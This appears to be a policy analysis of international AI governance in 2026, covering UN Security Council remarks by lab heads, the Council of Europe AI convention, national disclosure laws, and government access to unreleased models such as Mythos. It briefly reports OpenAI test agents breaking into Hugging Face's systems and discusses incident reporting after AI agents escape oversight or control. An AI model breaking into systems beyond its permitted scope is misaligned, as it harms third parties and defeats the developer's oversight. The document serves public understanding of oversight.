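| Bengio | A common definition of incidents and a shared reporting system; licensing of frontier AI | Disclosure, plus official permission |

Amodei was the only speaker whose reported requests covered all three kinds. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he also proposed "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. But he asked governments to build the system, and none of his reported remarks would oblige Anthropic to give a foreign institute access to a model in the meantime. In the same year, Anthropic withheld one of its newer models from Britain's institute.

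Altman said AI companies should not build systems unless they could provide strong evidence that they could align those systems with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, although Xinhua's account does not mention who would judge the evidence. Altman also told members that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Indian Express.

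Delangue's request was the most specific: he asked for agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. With the full trace of an incident, outside experts could check the developer's explanation instead of relying on it alone. But traces can contain private data or instructions for repeating an attack, so a rule would have to specify who may see them.

Bengio went furthest by calling for licences, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). A licensing authority could refuse permission, whereas a government that only receives reports may learn of a danger but have no power to act on it. The call presumably reflected his own view, since the Panel may not prescribe policy.

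The company heads may have made these requests because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, and so has good reason to want rules that bind everyone. Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company". A less charitable reading is that large developers can afford compliance better than small ones, and risk little by asking for rules in a body where their home government can veto them. Whatever their motive, the requests are useful to middle powers, because a minister who wants incident reports can now cite the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in support.

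### The American refusal and the Chinese position

The United States had changed its position by Korea's debate in 2025, nine months after Blinken chaired the Council. Its representative said at the debate, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", and called talk of "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress.

President Trump repeated the refusal in the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before France's meeting. He said the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Arab News, he added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", and said the government would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice.

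According to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to stop development or restrict it through new global structures. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. He said international bodies should focus on "sharing best practices to build domestic capacity" and not set up "a global regulatory scheme".

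Kratsios had a point about expertise, since few governments have the staff to judge a frontier model. But a foreign government can't understand an unreleased model unless the developer discloses its test results or lets someone examine it. His argument is therefore a reason to avoid writing detailed rules too early, and also some reason to request disclosure and access. In the reported passages, neither he nor Trump ruled out voluntary reports to other countries.

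China was more supportive of international cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for continuous improvement of regulatory frameworks, for emergency response and for cross-border cooperation. He said countries should "attach equal importance to development and security" and work together more closely to steer AI "for good, and for humanity". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes this as a call for shared global governance. The call fits China's earlier statements to the Council. In 2023 China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse" (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*), and in 2025 it urged countries to reach a consensus on governing the technology.

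Fu's words fit most of what middle powers have asked for, but he is not reported to have offered anything from Chinese developers, such as test results or notice of accidents. China could interpret emergency response to include telling other countries about a dangerous incident. A middle power could test whether it does by asking Beijing to report incidents at Chinese companies.

Even with Chinese support, a binding resolution requiring developers to report to the UN could face two vetoes. The United States has objected, and Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus.

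The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. Before the two presidents met that week, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the outcome as a narrow deal on AI incidents. It overlaps with what Altman, Amodei and Bengio had asked for, but a deal between two governments doesn't entitle others to be notified. Britain will have another chance to raise the subject with both countries in 2027, when it chairs the G20, to which they belong. Miliband said AI would be at the centre of the British presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

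## Does the Council of Europe convention bind private developers?

A treaty avoids the Security Council's veto because it needs only the consent of the states that join it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. On 5 September 2024, in Vilnius, it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (number 225 in its treaty series).

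The convention does not bind private developers directly. Most of its obligations begin "Each Party shall", and a party is a state or the EU. Each party chooses how far to apply the rules to companies. In December 2026 the convention was not yet in force, so even the governments that had signed it did not have to carry it out.

### Who negotiated it and who has joined

A Council of Europe committee wrote the convention between June 2022 and March 2024, according to EU Monitor. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and Mexico, joined the talks. China, South Korea and Singapore did not. They could join the convention only after it takes effect, and only if every party agreed to invite them.

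The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the UK, Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, the United States and the EU. Australia, France and Finland had not signed, though the EU's membership of the convention covers French and Finnish territory in matters where the EU has authority.

Signing shows support, but a state becomes a party only when it ratifies. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). No one else had ratified by 23 October. The convention takes effect more than three months after five signatories have ratified, at least three of them Council of Europe members. Even if four more signatories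 had ratified on 24 October, it would not have taken effect until February 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, a legal review or new domestic rules. It would also create a body to interpret the convention and monitor how governments apply it, which some governments may not want. The article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mainly signals support. The general law of treaties already requires signatories to avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose.

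### The choice each party makes about companies

Under Article 3(1)(a) (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and "private actors acting on their behalf". The accompanying explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is a guide and not an authoritative interpretation, counts work under government contracts as acting on their behalf. If Britain's health service hired an American developer to help sort patients by urgency, Britain would have to make sure that the work met the convention's standards. This is the strongest way the convention can bind a foreign company, but it depends on the company wanting the contract.

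Frontier developers do most of their work for themselves, and Article 3(1)(b) covers that work. A party must "address risks and impacts" from private AI activities in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

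According to the explanatory report, a party that chooses the second option has to do more than acknowledge a risk, but it need not pass a new law and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore cite voluntary promises by companies, such as those made in Seoul, as part of its compliance with a binding treaty.

The Dutch Treaty Database shows only three declarations on this point:

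| Signatory | Ratified by 23 October 2026? | Declaration on private companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Will apply the convention's principles and obligations, through the AI Act, to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU |
| Norway | No | Will apply the convention's principles and obligations |
| Ukraine | No | Will take "other appropriate measures" |
| UK, Canada, Japan, US | No | None yet |

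The EU's declaration adds few new requirements for developers, since the AI Act already applied to them. Norway made the broadest promise, but did so in a single sentence without specifying which law would implement it.

### What falls outside

Article 3(2) lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests from the convention, as long as they respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so a developer's work for an intelligence agency can fall outside the convention. If the developer sells the same model to banks, the convention still covers the banks' use. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether.

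Governments tend to treat a frontier model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons as a security matter. A party to the convention could therefore argue that the security exemption covers tests for such abilities, even though these are the tests other governments most want to know about.

Article 3(3) is a bigger obstacle to applying the convention to unreleased models. It excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless the developer tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An ordinary test on a closed network would not meet that condition, but OpenAI's tests in July 2026, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, might, particularly if the agents could reach people's private data.

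The exclusion ends once a developer makes a system available. The explanatory report states that the system should then comply with the convention "in principle", including in its design. A regulator could thus ask about a released model's training, but only after the developer had decided to release it.

### Transparency, testing and follow-up

Article 8, the convention's general request for disclosure, requires each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". It does not list any documents or set a deadline. The explanatory report suggests that developers could describe a system's known limitations, training methods and quality checks, but it also tells governments to weigh disclosure against trade secrets and national security.

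The report also briefly raises a form of verification. It says one option "in some cases" is to protect employees who report misconduct or speak up about whether a company's public statements are true. Staff could reveal, for instance, that a company never carried out a promised pause. However, parties to the convention can ignore this suggestion.

Under Article 14, parties must ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies. The information is meant to help people challenge decisions made with AI, such as the refusal of a loan or benefit. The parties decide which systems have a significant enough effect.

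Article 16 comes closest to the pre-deployment testing that governments discussed at Bletchley. It requires parties to have measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include documentation of the risks and "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes. The explanatory report adds that testing "may include" giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

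A party could use Article 16 to require tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, since an attack would threaten people's right to life. But the article does not list dangerous abilities or set a threshold at which a developer must stop. Parties "shall" require testing "where appropriate", so each government decides whether a given model needs a test at all. Parties must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights, but each reaches its own conclusion.

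Follow-up also takes place between governments. Each party must report on its measures to implement the convention within two years of joining, and periodically after that, to a Conference of the Parties made up of government representatives. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the convention, but it cannot fine a company or demand its records. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

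Each party must also have an independent domestic body with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources" to oversee compliance, and may give this role to an existing regulator. Any real pressure on a developer would come from this body, using whatever powers national law gives it.

### How the private-sector clause was negotiated

Late in the talks, a December 2023 draft in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still had competing options in brackets, even in its preamble. Press reports from the final months named the United States as the main government trying to limit the treaty to public bodies unless a party chose to include companies. The final text is a compromise that requires each party to do something about private developers but lets it choose how much. Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, also attributes the way the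 treaty covers public authorities and companies to the setting in which governments negotiated it, in an article titled *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, had staff in the EU's delegation. In March 2024, shortly before the talks ended, it warned that the draft was so general and declaratory that countries would apply it differently. The declarations from Norway and Ukraine suggest it was right, at least about how countries would apply the convention to companies.

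The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, welcomed the draft convention but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". CAIDP, a civil-society group that follows AI policy, reported the Assembly's regret in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* and described the gap as potentially a significant loophole in enforcement. The draft on PACE's website already covered public and private actors separately, in subparagraphs (a) and (b), and governments kept that division when they adopted the convention in May 2024.

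The drafters defend the convention's flexibility in the explanatory report, saying that parties need some freedom because their legal systems differ and people use AI in so many settings. They mention the aim of bringing in "the largest possible number of States" only when they explain a separate clause for federal countries, but the same reasoning probably applies to how the treaty treats companies. A strict treaty that the United States did not join would have left out the home government of most frontier developers. A looser one might bring it in, and the drafters expected parties that started with weaker measures to develop their approach over time.

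So far this has only partly worked. The United States, Canada, Japan and the UK all signed, and might not have if the text had required them to regulate companies. But none of them has ratified, and the one party that has, the EU, already had a law for companies and did not need the weaker option. The Council of Europe also dealt with a developer directly in 2026, when it signed a cooperation agreement on human rights and AI with Microsoft (Council of Europe, 2026), though such an agreement depends on the company's consent.

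### What could three parties require of a Californian company?

Suppose the convention is in force and Canada, Japan and the UK are parties, but the United States has only signed it. If a company in California has trained a powerful model but not released it, the convention alone would not allow Canada, Japan or the UK to require the company to do anything.

If Canada asked the company for its test results under Article 8, the company could reply that the article covers the rules Canada must have, and that Article 3(3) excludes research on an unreleased system. The convention also does not extend Canadian authority to California. Canada could turn to Washington, but the United States would not be a party, and declining to pass on a company's results would hardly defeat the treaty's purpose.

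Japan asks to test the model before release. Article 16 seems to support this request because it mentions testing before first use. The convention also excludes research, however, and the two provisions are hard to reconcile unless the duty to test begins when a developer prepares to put the model on a party's market. On that reading, Japan could make testing a condition of sale in Japan, but would have no claim to test a model that the developer didn't plan to sell there. Japan could also decide that voluntary tests were enough.

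The UK may be better placed, because its AI Security Institute might already have tested the model by agreement with the company. If so, the best option for Canada and Japan would be to ask the UK for the institute's findings. Under Article 25(2), parties "shall, as appropriate", exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. Article 3(3) explicitly preserves this duty for unreleased systems. The UK could still refuse on the grounds that the findings concerned national security or that sharing them was not "appropriate". It also could not use the article to get more information from the company.

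The answer is less clear if the company's own staff use the model every day, for example to write software. The convention does not define "made available for use". A government could argue that a model in daily use has left the research stage, while the company could say that it has not made the model available to outsiders.

If a test harmed people in Canada, the exclusion would probably no longer apply and Canada would have to address the risk, but it would still need its own laws and courts to reach the company. Article 22 allows parties to give people more protection than the convention does, so all three governments could pass stricter laws. Any duty on the company would come from those laws.

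American ratification would have more effect than anything these three governments could do as parties, because the United States has authority over the company. It would have to address the risks from its own developers, report on how it did so and, as appropriate, share information with the other parties. It could still choose voluntary measures. As a federal state, it could also reserve the right to leave matters under state control to California, and would then only have to give California a favourable opinion of the convention's provisions and encourage it to act.

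## Which national laws require foreign developers to disclose anything?

The Council of Europe convention leaves the regulation of companies to each government, so a developer's legal duties depend on where it does business. Laws in the EU and South Korea require foreign frontier developers to give a regulator information about the safety of their models. Japan's law directs companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for those that don't. The UK, Canada, Singapore and Australia have no frontier AI statute, although in late 2026 the British Parliament was considering a bill that would let the government gather information about some incidents involving AI agents.

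| | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Companies whose models took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and affect Korean users | Companies that develop or use AI |
| What, and to whom | Technical documents and serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office; a summary of training content to the public | Results of risk assessment and safety monitoring to the science ministry | No fixed content; companies must cooperate with government measures |
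| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; loss of the market | Up to 30 million won (about $21,000) for defying an order; suspension of the service | None |
| Models never offered locally | Mostly outside the law | Probably outside the law | Not excluded, but the government cannot compel an answer |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in France, Germany, Finland and the other member states, including to foreign companies that put a model on the EU market. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists the duties, which have applied since August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the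 risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the AI Office of such a model "without delay", according to EUbusiness.

For the first year, the AI Office could only help companies comply, but its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reports that the AI Office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

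These powers cover both disclosure and access, which allows some verification. The AI Office can test a model and compare the results with the company's documents, and the Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. No summit text gave a government similar powers. But a French or German minister cannot use these powers directly, because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

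The Commission sent its first requests within weeks. In late August, it asked more than 30 AI companies about safety and security, then about transparency and copyright, according to Foo's *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est « bien armée »*, a Reuters interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. Her figures add up to roughly the same total, so the Commission probably questioned closer to ten companies than 30 about safety.

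She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Because Chinese companies kept their Seoul promises poorly, a legal demand may be the only way to get safety information from some of them. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate the models.

In October Virkkunen was still assessing the answers. Nemko Digital points out that the requests are not public findings that anyone broke the law. Fines for model providers are capped at 3 percent of turnover. Foo writes that the requests could lead to fines of up to 7 percent, but that ceiling applies to banned uses of AI.

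### Is the AI Act enough for rogue systems?

On 9 October 2026, EU technology chief Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, as CNA also reported. She argued that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, and that legislators had allowed for future developments by requiring risk assessment, outside expertise and continued monitoring. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the regulators. In August, she had called a loss of human control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*).

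Her claim is strongest for models that a company sells or plans to sell in the EU, because the duty to manage their risks also applies during development. It is much weaker for models that a company keeps for its own use. The Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the market, and its preamble largely excludes models used only internally. If a developer outside the EU had an accident like the Hugging Face break-in with a model it never meant to sell in the EU, the AI Office might have no right to a report, even if the victims were European.

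There is also some doubt about whether the AI Office can use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen told TVN24 that evaluating advanced models is getting harder and takes a lot of expertise and time. The EU's delay to its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI does not directly affect the office's powers over model providers.

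### Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) calls Korea the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier systems. That is true only if the EU is excluded, because its rules had already applied for more than five months.

South Korea's threshold for "high-performance" AI is 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. Article 32 sets out the safety duties for these systems, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, though the public doesn't necessarily see them. Separate rules apply to "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in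 health care, and one system can fall under both sets of rules.

The Act also applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users (Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*). To make this enforceable, it requires larger foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative. According to guidance from the US International Trade Administration, the requirement applies to companies that meet any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million Korean users a day over three months. OpenAI and Google would both have to comply (Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*).

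The representative must answer the government's inquiries and handle safety reports, so the ministry has someone in Korea to hold responsible. But the thresholds for appointing a representative measure a company's size, while the safety duty depends on training compute. A small foreign laboratory that gives away a very powerful model might therefore have to send the ministry a safety report without having to appoint anyone in Korea.

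The fines are very small. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the American law firm Cooley, gives a maximum of 30 million won, which is 0.3 percent of the AI revenue that triggers the duty to appoint a representative. Fineable offences include defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection, but not failing to submit a safety report. The ministry would apparently have to order the company to submit the report, and could fine it only if it refused. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which developers have more reason to fear than the fines.

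For now, Korea is barely using these powers. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the obligations but promised to enforce them flexibly. AlgeriaTech writes that the grace period delays only fines, until 22 January 2027, and that inspections and orders can go ahead. But the International Trade Administration and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, which are probably more reliable, both report that the ministry is also putting off most investigations for at least a year. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

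Shin & Kim describe Korea's rules as applying when a company offers a covered type of AI. A Korean official could therefore ask how a developer assessed the risks of a model offered in Korea, including risks that arose during training, but would have little basis for asking about a model the developer uses only internally.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage AI research and use. Under Article 7, companies that develop or use AI "must" cooperate with measures taken by national and local government. Article 16 directs the government to study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it learns.

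The verb is as strong as any in the EU or Korean laws, but the Act contains no fines and no power to order a company to hand over documents. It also does not specify any information that a frontier developer must provide, such as test results or incidents. Nothing in the Act limits cooperation to products on sale, so a ministry could ask OpenAI about an unreleased model, but OpenAI could decline without breaking any specific rule.

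This may be more effective than it looks, because companies in Japan tend to follow ministry guidance anyway. A foreign developer with few Japanese customers has less reason to follow it.

### The UK's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, the new government repeated the aim in vaguer terms in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws. It then postponed the bill several times and never published it.

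In July 2026 the UK's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department responsible for AI and cyber security. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AI went to the Cabinet Office and cyber security to the culture department, and that experts feared the split would stall the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. By September the government still had no frontier AI bill, and at least one member of the House of Lords was trying to use the cyber bill instead. In a parliamentary list of amendments, Lord Clement-Jones refers to a proposed clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the AI Security Institute.

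AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced the government's own plan on 12 October. He said changes to the cyber bill would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and reducing AI risks across essential services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The official announcement committed the government only to examining stronger legal protections (WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but this was only a request.

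Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plan put "no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she warned that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. That is true of the cyber bill's main reporting rule, under which a hospital or water company would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours but the developer whose agent carried it out would not.

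The government tabled an amendment on AI incidents a week later, on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment goes much further than Polo feared. If a British energy company or data centre used a foreign model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect the developer and require it to test its models. Smith warns that such regulation would delay British access to new models, citing research that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in the UK compared with the US. But the UK had no frontier AI statute, so that figure can't show how much one would affect access.

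Other accounts describe a narrower power. Miller, who works at an AI security company, writes in the opinion article *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example during the Commons debate in late November, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller adds that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

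Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the details depend on secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. It also reports that the government wants to share information internationally under the bill only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. This would allow Canada and Australia to receive British findings, but not Japan, Korea or Singapore.

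At the end of November, Burnham again asked AI companies to be transparent. In 10 Downing Street's press release on his remarks, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, the government promised to pass the cyber bill but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

### Canada after the AI and Data Act

Canada got further than Britain because its government introduced a bill. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, was presented in June 2022. It would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce risks, publish plain-language descriptions of those systems and give the minister records on request. The government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so it lapsed.

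The government has since revisited parts of the subject in two bills, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly, for instance by reducing harmful content and having a plan for users who talk about suicide or violence. Bill C-36, a privacy bill introduced five days later, would require organisations to be open about significant automated decisions they make about people. The most serious privacy offences could bring fines of C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue.

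OpenAI would probably have duties under both bills because Canadians use its products. But in the published descriptions, neither bill requires a developer to disclose tests for dangerous capabilities or accidents in its laboratory. The regulator that would enforce the bills does not exist yet, and officials expected to need 18 months to set it up, according to CityNews' *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026).

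When a reporter asked in September whether Canada was leading international work on AI safety, AI minister Evan Solomon pointed to the proposed chatbot rules and to funding for Yoshua Bengio's research (Karadeglija, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). The summary of the November budget in Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) includes plans to regulate digital safety and data protection but mentions no law for frontier developers.

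### Australia and Singapore

In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including general-purpose models. They would have required developers to test their models and keep records that others could check. The government dropped the proposal in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and decided to rely on existing laws and a new safety institute instead.

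Singapore has preferred voluntary guidance. Its 2024 framework for generative AI encourages developers to report incidents and to publish standard information about their models, similar to food labels, but a foreign company can sell its model there without doing either. Singapore's privacy and consumer laws also apply to AI products, and a regulator could use them to question a company about a leak of personal data or false advertising. Those laws were not written to make a developer disclose how its model performed on a test about viruses when the model has harmed nobody.

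## What happened when governments sought access to unreleased or restricted models?

Few national laws let officials test a model before its release, so most governments have had to negotiate with the developers. In 2025 and 2026 the UK, Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore signed memorandums of understanding (written statements of intent) with leading American companies. In 2026 the US government twice restricted what American developers could share abroad, and the memorandums gave the other governments no legal way to object.

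### What the developers promised

| Government | Developer and date | What they agreed on safety |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Anthropic, February 2025 | Continue joint research on capabilities and security risks |
| UK | OpenAI, July 2025 | Work together on risks, which "may include" a programme for sharing technical information |
| UK | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models; exchange of technical information |
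| Japan | Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange information on how to evaluate models |
| Japan | OpenAI, May 2026 | Exchange views on evaluation and cybersecurity |
| Australia | Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Work with Korea's institute on research and best practices |
| South Korea | OpenAI, June 2026 | Exchange technical information to develop evaluations suited to Korea |
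| South Korea | Anthropic, June 2026 | Evaluate models with Korea's institute; share information on cyber threats |
| Singapore | Microsoft, June 2026 | Explore ways to get access to frontier models for safety testing |

Only Google DeepMind clearly promised access to its models. The promise appears in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) from DSIT, then Britain's technology department. The memorandum does not define "technical access" or mention testing before release. It runs for 36 months and names Google LLC of California as the company. Writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) explain that the institute had been testing Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023 and that the new agreement extended the work to research.

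The UK's other two agreements are vaguer. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions information sharing only as a possible part of the partnership. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues existing research and promises no access. All three agreements are expressly voluntary and not legally binding, so Britain's tests still depended on the companies agreeing to them.

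The Australian Government (2026) described its memorandum with Anthropic as "not intended to have legal effect". The official summaries in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) and *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) suggest that Japan's agreements with the two companies concern testing methods. Knowing how a company tests its models would help Japanese officials design their own tests, but they would still need access to a model to run them.

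Korea's agreement with Anthropic goes further. DigitalToday's *Science ministry Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026) reports that it covers safety evaluations, including red-teaming, of models and AI agents. Anthropic (2026) mentions Korean-language evaluations but not tests of agents. Neither account mentions unreleased models. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agreement is about evaluation methods, and MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) adds that it focuses on high-risk uses. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) has one sentence on the company's work with the Korean institute.

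Singapore addressed access most directly, but only as something to explore. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) links Singapore's agreement with Microsoft to worries about Anthropic's Mythos model. Singapore had also signed agreements with OpenAI and Google. Singapore EDB, the country's economic development agency, presents these mainly as plans to use AI. The safety work with Google includes shared benchmarks for testing models in several languages, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*.

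Canada obtained less formal cooperation from OpenAI. In April 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country's safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). He seems to have meant the company's procedures, in which case the institute received information rather than access to a model.

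### Who got Mythos in the spring of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but decided not to release it to the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026), the company claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The first participants were 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

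The US government was ahead of other governments in getting access to Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before announcing the model, and the National Security Agency got access to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). The same article describes Mythos as partly "theatre", because the founder of a security company had shown that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. But a government without access could not check for itself how much of the alarm was justified.

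Britain's AI Security Institute received the model to test and in April published an evaluation of how it performed in simulated cyberattacks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

Other governments mainly wanted to use Mythos for defence. Using this model overlapped with testing it more than usual, because the same ability to find security flaws made it both useful and dangerous. A cyber agency that ran Mythos on its own networks would learn how good it was at finding flaws, but little about the model's safeguards or its knowledge of biology.

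On 2 June, Canada and Japan confirmed that they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that Canada had joined Project Glasswing and had access through its cyber security centre (Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026)). Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said in Tokyo that the Japanese government and several financial institutions also had access (Adnkronos' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026)). Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that day, and each had to meet security requirements first (MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026)).

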